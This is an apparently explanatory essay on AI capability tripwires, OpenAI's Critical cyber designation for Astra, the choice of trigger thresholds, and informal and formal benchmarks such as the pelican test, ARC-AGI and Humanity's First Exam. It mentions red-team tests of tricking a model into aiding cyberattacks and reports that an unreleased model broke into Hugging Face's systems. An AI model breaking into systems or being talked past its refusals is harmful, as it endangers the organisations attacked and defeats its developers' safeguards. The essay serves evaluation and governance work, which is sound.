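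1. **There is a plausible route to harm.** A widely available model with the capability would, without safeguards, add to the risks society already faces.
2. **The safeguards are difficult.** If a cheap and quick measure would remove the risk, developers can adopt it straight away and don't need a tripwire. Making a model's files very hard to steal, on the other hand, may take years of preparation.
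3. **The potential damage is very high.** Karnofsky looks for a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing over $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of one costing over $100 billion.
4. **The description can guide a limit eval.** It must be specific enough for someone to design the hardest practicable test of the capability.
5. **The capability might arrive fairly soon.** He mostly considers things that some human experts can already do and that a remote worker could do through a computer.

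For the third criterion, Karnofsky asks how much damage would remain after society responds. AI that is good at fraud might do a lot of damage at first, but banks would then spend more on detecting fraud, perhaps with the same AI.

He ends up with six candidates. The first is AI that helps a novice make a basic chemical or biological weapon, and the second is AI that helps a state programme develop an advanced one. Two more concern cyberattacks, and the last two are AI that makes mass persuasion much cheaper and AI that automates AI research. He stresses that this is a sketch. When he wrote it in 2024, nobody had published an in-depth analysis of any of these threats.

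Limit evals are meant to make vague thresholds testable. Karnofsky quotes AI companies' policies from the time. Google's referred to "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's to "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's to access that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe. Two evaluators could disagree about whether the same model met any of these descriptions.

To test for dangerous persuasion, Karnofsky would have experts try to use AI to change people's votes more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing can. Experimenters would randomly assign volunteers to an AI-based method or a traditional one and compare how many people each method persuaded per dollar. For cyberattacks, people about as skilled as those in a middling state programme would use the AI to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. They would take no sensitive data and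 would tell each organisation how they got in. There is a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

Tests like these are too slow and expensive to run on every new model, so Karnofsky pairs them with cheaper prerequisite tests. Describing the limit eval first, even if nobody will run it for years, helps designers of the cheaper tests know what ability they are trying to rule out.

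### A threshold in practice

Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for his cyber tripwires than for some of the others. But OpenAI's first announcement that a model had reached a Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework was for cybersecurity. The framework sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* describes two ways a model can meet the threshold. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

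On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI based this on expert judgement and a few days of internal evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

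OpenAI still acted on it, pausing any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and beginning to monitor the model for dangerous actions throughout training and testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by 18 August OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind.

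After more evaluations, OpenAI made the designation official on 1 September and released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance.

The "Critical" threshold required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it didn't require keeping the model in the laboratory. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reported that only a small group of testers would at first get the advanced cybersecurity features. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but still complied with about one in twelve. Axios' *OpenAI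 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also mistakenly stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Where to set the trigger

OpenAI took its first measures when it could not rule out the capability, well before it was sure. Whether that is sensible depends on how harmful it would be to delay or restrict a harmless model after a false alarm, compared with releasing a dangerous one without enough protection after a missed warning.

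Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra cost of a miss, over and above what the safeguards would have cost. Adding safeguards is the better choice when the expected cost of a miss is greater than that of a false alarm:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

If a false alarm costs $1 billion and a miss costs $20 billion, the developer should act when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%, even though a model at that threshold is probably harmless.

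A developer has to choose the test score that sets off the safeguards. Suppose that one in ten new models is dangerous and that a false alarm again costs $1 billion. The table gives invented pass rates for four possible trigger scores, and the expected cost per model for three costs of a miss.

| Trigger score | Dangerous models that reach it | Harmless models that reach it | Expected cost if a miss costs $2 billion | If a miss costs $20 billion | If a miss costs $200 billion |
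|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 40% | $362 million | $380 million | **$560 million** |
| 50% | 95% | 15% | $145 million | **$235 million** | $1,135 million |
| 70% | 80% | 5% | **$85 million** | $445 million | $4,045 million |
| 90% | 50% | 1% | $109 million | $1,009 million | $10,009 million |

The lowest costs in the last three columns are $85 million, $235 million and $560 million. As a miss becomes more expensive, the best trigger score falls from 70% to 50% to 30%.

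Even when a trigger is well placed, most of its alarms can be false. If a miss costs $20 billion and the trigger score is 50%, 9.5% of all models would set off a correct alarm and 13.5% a false one, so about 59% of alarms would be false. Raising the trigger score so that a larger share of alarms were correct would make the developer worse off.

A cheap first response lets a developer act on weaker evidence. If pausing some work for a few weeks costs $100 million and prevents the same $20 billion loss, the pause is worth it when p is above about 0.5%. OpenAI responded to Astra in this way, taking precautions in early August and making a formal decision after further tests.

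The cost of a miss is the hardest number to estimate. Sarma and colleagues explain why people disagree about it. If AI causes a disaster and nobody has prepared, the failure will be obvious, whereas the costs of too much caution are spread out and hard to see, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. They also point out that a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. In the table, a tenfold increase in M moves the best trigger, and two reasonable people could easily differ by that much.

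Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimate that most of the safety practices they discuss need more than two years of preparation. If developers started preparing only when a tripwire detected the capability, those practices would be ready more than two years too late. Developers therefore also need an earlier sign, which a canary task could provide.

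Clymer and colleagues' own thresholds, which came out of a workshop with 20 participants, show how hard it can be to test directly whether a threshold has been crossed. AI agents cross the first one when a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, so the paper suggests watching how much code agents write, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful staff find them. It describes the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

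### Do thresholds hold under pressure?

Critics doubt that companies will stick to a threshold once doing so becomes expensive. The company usually writes the rule, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it loses money if it decides its model is too dangerous to release. Vague wording makes it easier to decide that the model isn't. A company can also change the rule. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in the same month that it found Astra might have reached the Critical level.

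Some revision is reasonable, because people who write thresholds years in advance have to guess. Much of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023. One researcher told Field and colleagues that any threshold set early would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and that a ban based on it could block useful progress. Karnofsky also expects developers to start with educated guesses and refine them. The changes OpenAI described in August, such as more monitoring and tougher safeguards during training, made its practices stricter.

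The Astra case is some evidence that thresholds can hold, since OpenAI paused work and accepted extra costs before it was certain. But OpenAI had another reason to tighten security, because a different unreleased model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said the new measures were not solely a response to the breach, and outsiders can't tell how much the company would have done if the breach hadn't happened. The threshold also didn't require a long delay, as OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. A much harder test would be a threshold that required a company to hold back a finished model for a year while its competitors released theirs.

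The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about red lines. One called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least transparent. Five clearly preferred measures such as mandatory reporting, which would let governments see what companies were building and respond as things developed. Reporting could also make it harder to weaken a threshold quietly. A company that rewrote a threshold could publish which of its existing models met the old and new versions, so outsiders could see whether the rule had become clearer or just easier to satisfy.

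## Do quick informal checks track general capability?

Tripwire tests require expert teams, and companies run most of them in private. Outsiders judging a new model usually try something much easier, such as giving every model the same odd request and comparing the replies. These spot checks are a useful guide to capability only if the models that do well on them also do well at other things.

### The pelican test

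In October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison started asking models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG describes a picture in text, as a list of shapes and coordinates, so a language model can write one. But it has to place the wheels, pedals and beak without seeing the picture. Willison (2024) explained in *Pelicans on a bicycle* that he chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that models had no existing SVG of one on a bicycle to learn from. He tried the prompt on 16 models. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet drawing had two circles joined by a triangle for the bicycle and a grey oval for the bird's body.

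The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth* traces the idea to 2023, when Microsoft researchers had GPT-4 draw a unicorn in another text-based drawing language and presented the result as evidence of spatial reasoning.

By mid-2025 Willison had about thirty drawings, and comparing them by hand had become tedious. *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles* describes how he automated the comparisons. His program put two drawings side by side and had a language model pick the better one and explain why. He ran 500 comparisons, enough to cover each pair about once, and turned the results into a ranking like chess Elo ratings, in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points.

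In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) recalled that for the first year there was a "surprising correlation" between the quality of the pelican drawings and the quality of the models. The evidence is informal. The tournament ranked drawings, so one lucky drawing could move a model up the table, and the judge was a language model.

A correlation is also easier to find when the models differ a lot in general ability. Suppose the quality of a drawing depends on general ability plus an unrelated part, made up of luck and specific drawing skill. If the standard deviation of general ability across the models is twice that of the unrelated part, the correlation between drawing quality and general ability is about 0.89. If it is half that of the unrelated part, the correlation is about 0.45. Willison's first 16 models ranged from very small ones to some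 of the best available. Pelicans drawn by two leading models released in the same month are a much weaker guide to which model is more capable.

### Better pelicans from weaker models

In November 2025, about a year after the pelican test began, the model considered best changed five times. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of these models, but most practitioners preferred Claude Opus 4.5 for the next couple of months.

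A bigger mismatch came in April 2026, when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle's frame wrong. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is an open-weight (publicly downloadable) model whose 20.9-gigabyte file runs on Willison's laptop. Opus 4.7 was not a weak model, since it finished Pokémon Red the following month. Willison concluded in May that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

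By July he considered the connection "mostly severed". The open-weight model GLM-5.2 had drawn much better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but he didn't think it was as good a model as Fable. More fundamentally, he now wants to know whether a model can use tools reliably as a conversation grows longer, and a single drawing involves no tools and almost no conversation.

In September, Willison (2026) ran the same prompt at each of Claude Fable 5.1's five reasoning levels, which control how much work the model does before it answers (*Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*).

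| Reasoning level | Output tokens (pieces of text) | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,998 | 24 seconds | $0.10 |
| Medium | 1,977 | 23 seconds | $0.10 |
| High | 2,612 | 30 seconds | $0.13 |
| Extra high | 36,767 | 7 minutes 51 seconds | $1.83 |
| Max | 65,927 | 13 minutes 54 seconds | $3.30 |

The drawings at the three lowest levels looked much alike. Willison thought the one at the highest level was the best he had seen from any Anthropic model, with the legs on either side of the frame and a fish in the basket. It cost $3.30, 33 times as much as the cheapest. When two companies' models draw pelicans of different quality, some of the difference may come from how long each model worked. But even the $3.30 pelican had less flair, in Willison's view, than one by Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models.

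Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, also considers the test nearly saturated. The Decoder describes a larger task he tried, in which Claude Opus 5 turned one paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* into an animated 3D scene. The model wrote 5,500 lines of code in about two hours, for roughly ten dollars. It made some mistakes because it could check its animation only through screenshots. Models can differ more on a task like this, but there is no clear standard for passing, and Karpathy treats it as a rough impression rather than a measurement.

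### Did companies train for the pelican?

Weaker models may draw good pelicans because their developers trained them on the prompt. Willison (2025) argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that he would catch a company doing this by trying other animals on other vehicles and seeing that the results were worse. He also quoted a denial from an OpenAI employee. At the time, he found even the best models' pelicans "laughably awful", so any such training was not working well.

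He became less sure in February 2026, because someone at Google was evidently paying attention to this kind of picture. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and several similar drawings.

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran a much larger version of the check Willison had described. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to get 48 prompts, including the original. Seven models each drew every combination three times, which made 1,008 drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna rated each drawing from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how well the action fitted together, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

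Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. The low ranking doesn't rule out special training, because a pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw. A bicycle needs two matching wheels, a frame that reaches both, handlebars, a seat and pedals. The judge found one of these parts missing or disconnected in two-thirds of the bicycle drawings.

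Castillo therefore used a regression, which splits each score into parts:

score = developer's general quality + difficulty of the combination + developer's boost for pelicans + developer's boost for bicycles + developer's extra boost for the pair

Suppose a developer's drawings usually score 0.3 points above average, and pelicans on bicycles usually score 0.5 points below average. Without special training, we would expect its pelican on a bicycle to score about 0.2 points below average. If the drawing scores much higher than that, the last three parts of the sum will be large.

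The boosts were mostly close to zero. Those for pelicans ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was statistically significant. The largest boost for the exact pair was +0.35, for GLM-5.2, but it was too noisy to distinguish from chance (p = 0.12). Only Gemini 3.5 Flash's boost of +0.27 for bicycles was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.022). Castillo had run 21 significance tests, and about one in twenty gives a false positive at that threshold, so he expected roughly one such result even if nobody had trained for the test.

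He also looked for signs of a memorised picture. Pelicans on bicycles were the only combination in which all 21 drawings faced right. But 81% of all the bicycle drawings and 78% of all the pelican drawings faced right, as did 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters. Other details were no more suspicious. For example, every drawing of a flamingo in a boat included a sun, though no one suspects companies of training on that combination.

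The experiment, which cost about $80, could have missed a good deal. Castillo's estimates had margins of about ±0.6 points on average, so a modest boost would not have shown up. He did not check whether the judge would give the same scores twice. The regression also compares developers with one another, so if all seven had trained on the prompt equally, the improvement would look like a change in how hard the combination is, and every boost would still be near zero.

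Training on drawings in general would be even harder to detect, because it would improve all 48 combinations at once. Castillo thinks this is more plausible, at least for Google. It would also explain what Willison saw, since a developer can make a model better at SVG drawings without making it much better at anything else. But the experiment does not directly check the April mismatch, because Castillo tested neither Opus 4.7 nor the Qwen model that Willison ran on his laptop.

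### Counting letters

In 2024, many people asked chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but models that could write working software often answered two.

The mistake has to do with how language models process text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words or chunks of words, and gives the model a number for each one. Willison's pelican prompt has nine words and 37 letters, and OpenAI's software cuts it into ten tokens. If "strawberry" reaches the model as "straw" and "berry", the two numbers don't show which letters each chunk contains. The model can know how a chunk is spelled only if it learned the spelling from its training data.

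A wrong answer was therefore poor evidence about a model's reasoning. A right answer was also ambiguous. The model might have written the word out one letter at a time, so that each letter became a separate token, and then counted them, or it might have written a short program to count them. It might also have seen the answer in its training data, which became more likely as the question became famous.

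Writing the letters out is a small example of working through a problem in steps. From late 2024, developers released models that do this before answering, which helps with mathematics and programming as well as spelling. For a while, letter counting was a rough test of whether a model worked this way. These models still received text as tokens, so a correct count showed that they could work around this limit, not that they had begun to receive individual letters.

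A tester can guard against memorised answers by changing the word. A model that has memorised that "strawberry" has three r's may still miscount the letters in "blueberry". Using several words also makes it harder to pass by guessing.

### Trick questions and a human baseline

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice benchmark built around the same contrast between what people and models find easy. It has more than 200 questions that require only high-school knowledge. Some are about objects moving in space and time or about social situations, and others are trick questions whose wording invites a wrong answer. Nine people took the test and averaged 83.7%.

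The benchmark's makers used to state on its website that the human average was higher than the score of every model they had tested. The best of these, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. They have since crossed out that statement and the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's heading about human reasoning. Presumably a later model has matched or beaten the human average.

With only nine people in the baseline, it is hard to say when that happened. If their scores had a standard deviation of ten points, a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 76% to 91%, and Claude Fable's score would already have been well inside it. The baseline also depends on who the nine people were and how hard they concentrated, because people fall for trick questions too.

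As long as models scored below people, SimpleBench showed that models still lacked some ability that people find easy. Forecasters usually want to know whether the model with the highest score is also the best at other work, and the gap between models and people could not show that alone.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind took a more systematic approach to easy questions with the benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its questions are based on failures that people shared on social media after new models came out. Kelly and colleagues sorted these failures into narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a simple instruction, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, easy to answer without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

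In May and June 2026, the team also gave each candidate question four times to each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. This is a low bar, since a question that every model got wrong 1% of the time would still have had an 18% chance of being kept. Because the team selected for failures, the scores overstate how often models get ordinary questions wrong.

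The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one public example, the model sees a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

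Most benchmarks count a single success, but this one also measures whether a model succeeds every time. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in total. Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once, but on average they got all 16 answers right in 85.8% of families.

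GPT-6.2 Astra had the best all-correct score, 92.4%, and answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. Faisal gives all-correct scores of 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. If a model counts three mugs in a picture of four, further reasoning starts from the wrong number. In letter counting, by contrast, a model could get around its difficulty by writing out more steps.

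Human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% even though the team kept only original questions that at least three of four raters got right. Someone with that accuracy who made mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

The all-correct measure turns a very small error rate into a visible one. Suppose a model answers correctly 99.5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it gets all 16 answers right is:

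0.995¹⁶ ≈ 92.3%

A model that makes one mistake in 200 answers would therefore slip up somewhere in about one family in thirteen.

This is almost exactly GPT-6.2 Astra's all-correct score, but Astra answers correctly on 97.8% of tries, so it makes mistakes more than four times as often as a model that is right 99.5% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, its all-correct score would be only about 70%.

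Astra did better because its mistakes are clustered. It missed a clean sweep in 7.6% of families, about ten of the 136. If all its mistakes fell in those ten, it got roughly 29% of its answers wrong there and none elsewhere. The table shows how much clustering can matter for a model that is right 99.5% of the time overall.

| Where the mistakes fall | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
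| Every answer has a 0.5% chance of being wrong | 92.3% |
| Answers in one family in 20 have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the rest are always right | 95.9% |
| Every answer in one family in 200 is wrong, and the rest are always right | 99.5% |

Other researchers have found the same pattern in simple arithmetic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues wanted to estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000, which normally takes an enormous number of trials. They tested three fairly small models on school maths problems in which the numbers can vary. The failures were systematic, with models failing much more often on some versions of a problem than on others. By concentrating on those versions, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer trials.

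Clustering makes informal checks less reliable because they can either understate or overstate a model's ability. Someone who happens to try a question from one of Astra's ten bad families will see it fail repeatedly and may conclude that it can't do simple things, while someone who tries any other family could ask many questions without seeing a mistake.

### How long the checks lasted

The models that do best on easy questions don't always lead on broader measures of capability. Claude Fable 5.2's all-correct score on Humanity's First Exam was below those of the top five models. But at its highest setting, it led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. At the next setting down, it tied with its rivals. Answering elementary questions consistently also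 evidently doesn't ensure that a model understands what users want. thezvi reports that most of the feedback on Astra 6.2 was negative because the model often misunderstands their requests.

Humanity's First Exam may still be a useful measure of reliability, though perhaps not for long. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its release, and invites the public to submit new questions that models get wrong.

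Of these checks, only the pelican drawing has reasonable, if informal, evidence that it tracked general quality across many models, and it did so for about a year. It would have stopped doing so even without cheating, because weaker models could eventually draw an excellent pelican and the work people cared about moved to long tasks with tools. Letter counting was useful more narrowly, as a sign that a model worked in steps, until models could have learned the answer in training. SimpleBench stopped separating people from the best models in 2026.

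Willison still finds the pelican test informative when he compares successive models from one developer. For example, Kimi K3's drawing was clearly better than Kimi 2.5's. Models from the same family are more likely to share training methods and a drawing style, so there are fewer explanations for a better drawing other than greater capability.

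## What did famous test tasks signal when models solved them?

Willison didn't base his pelican test on a theory of intelligence, but other researchers have built tests around a theory of what machines lack, so that a success would mean something definite. Models have now solved two of the best known, a set of ambiguous sentences from 2010 and a series of puzzles that began in 2019.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

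In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that used pairs of nearly identical sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. People pick the right object without noticing the ambiguity, presumably because they know how containers work. Levesque expected a machine to need similar knowledge. He named the test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained such a pair.

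Simple tricks don't work on these pairs. A tester shows the program one randomly chosen sentence from each pair and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that always picks the nearest noun would give the same answer for both versions, so it would be right half the time, no better than guessing. Levesque also tried to exclude pairs that word association could solve. For example, he ruled out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People get about 95% of the questions right.

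For most of a decade, programs did little better than chance on the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the only contest, held in 2016, in which the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems. In 2018 a system reached 57.1% on the original sentences, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). One system scored 72.5% in May 2019, and another scored 90.1% that November.

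Some researchers had predicted how the Winograd Schema Challenge would be solved, though not when. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who was helping to build the test, that it would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

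The successful systems were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on many similar pronoun questions. They could choose between two nouns but often could not give or even recognise the right explanation for their choice. Other AI of the time was also far from having common sense. OpenAI's GPT-2, the best-known language model of 2019, wrote fluent paragraphs but often drifted off topic.

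Shortcuts explain part of the result. Researchers found that simple word patterns gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences that most studies used. A program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score about 57%, roughly what the best system managed in 2018 but far below 90%. A later study attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, other clues in the sentences, and answers that models could have picked up from their training text. Scores dropped significantly when the study corrected for these.

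But that study covered only fine-tuned systems. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored just under 90% on pronoun questions without being fine-tuned on them, although some of the test sentences had appeared in its training data. This weakened the claim that models could pass only if they were trained for the test.

Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and another of the test's creators, conclude that the questions were easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that machines would need common sense to work out what a pronoun means because people use it to do so. The sentences also covered only a small part of common sense, and only one required reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs. The group now suggests larger tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document, even though these are harder to mark.

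The success did signal that the method, training on huge amounts of text, would soon solve many other language problems. Someone who drew that conclusion in 2019 would have been right, and it was probably more useful than the mistaken conclusion that machines had acquired common sense.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every closed shape", and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old solutions helps little.

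Chollet argued that skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He thought intelligence was the ability to learn new skills efficiently. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, therefore defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. People find the puzzles easy. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

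Models took about five years to solve version 1 of ARC-AGI. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 88% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon adopted this approach. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* credits version 1 with identifying the breakthrough when models had already saturated other benchmarks. As with the Winograd sentences, the success was a good sign that a new method worked.

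ARC Prize released version 2 of ARC-AGI in March 2025, keeping only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. That August, GPT-5 scored 9.9% and Grok 4 about 16%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. In December, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's system cost $30 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

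Version 3 replaced the grids with hundreds of small games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal and has to discover them by playing. When the test launched in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. Semafor called it a potential canary and reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

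The improvement took less than six months. The table uses scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
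| November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Anyone who waited for this canary before taking AI seriously would have waited too long, because these models could already do a great deal. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on version 3, since by the company's account the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. By the time GPT-6 Astra succeeded in September, AI systems had earned full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI had classified Astra as a Critical cybersecurity risk.

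### Why Astra got two scores on one day

The version 3 figures in the table are not all comparable, because they come from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize reported both scores on the day OpenAI released the model.

The Standard harness keeps the notes a model chooses to write but discards its private reasoning after each move. If the model works out on move 10 that a red square opens a door and doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again on move 11. OpenAI examined the official harness in July and also found that it deleted the oldest part of the game's history once the history passed 175,000 characters.

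Like OpenAI's products, the Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses a long history instead of deleting part of it. Unlike the aids in the early Gemini harnesses for Pokémon, neither feature gives the model information about the games.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
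| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped mainly in the Standard harness, where the model had to reconstruct much of the game before each move. It made little difference when the model kept its memory. Oddly, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort. Perhaps it did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness preserved.

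The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. On games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in it, so the fair measure of OpenAI's progress is the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which made the improvement look much larger. The 99.9% score is more useful for someone who wants to know whether an AI product can learn these games at all.

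Astra's score of 62.7% is less of a failure than it sounds, because it measures how efficiently the model solved the games. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes with the median for people who completed the same level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI has an interest in the result and based its estimate on the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on hidden ones.

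### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra general intelligence

Before launching version 3, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that solved a game might need many more actions than a person. This prediction failed when Astra, run with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described this as effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark.

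ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. At launch, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of what people do lacks. Someone starting a business, for example, has to decide what to aim for, and the same action can have a different result the next day. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve version 3 in the Standard harness, which Astra failed to do.

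Chollet's own argument for the test supports this caution. He reasoned that a true AGI would eventually solve version 3 because ordinary people can. That makes solving the games a prerequisite for AGI rather than proof of it. ARC Prize is now considering ways to test AI for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

### Dated forecasts and their results

Neither test had an agreed date by which models were expected to pass, so it is hard to say how surprised people should have been. Other forecasters did commit to dates or scores.

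In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known expert survey, in which 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for the following years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions.

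| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
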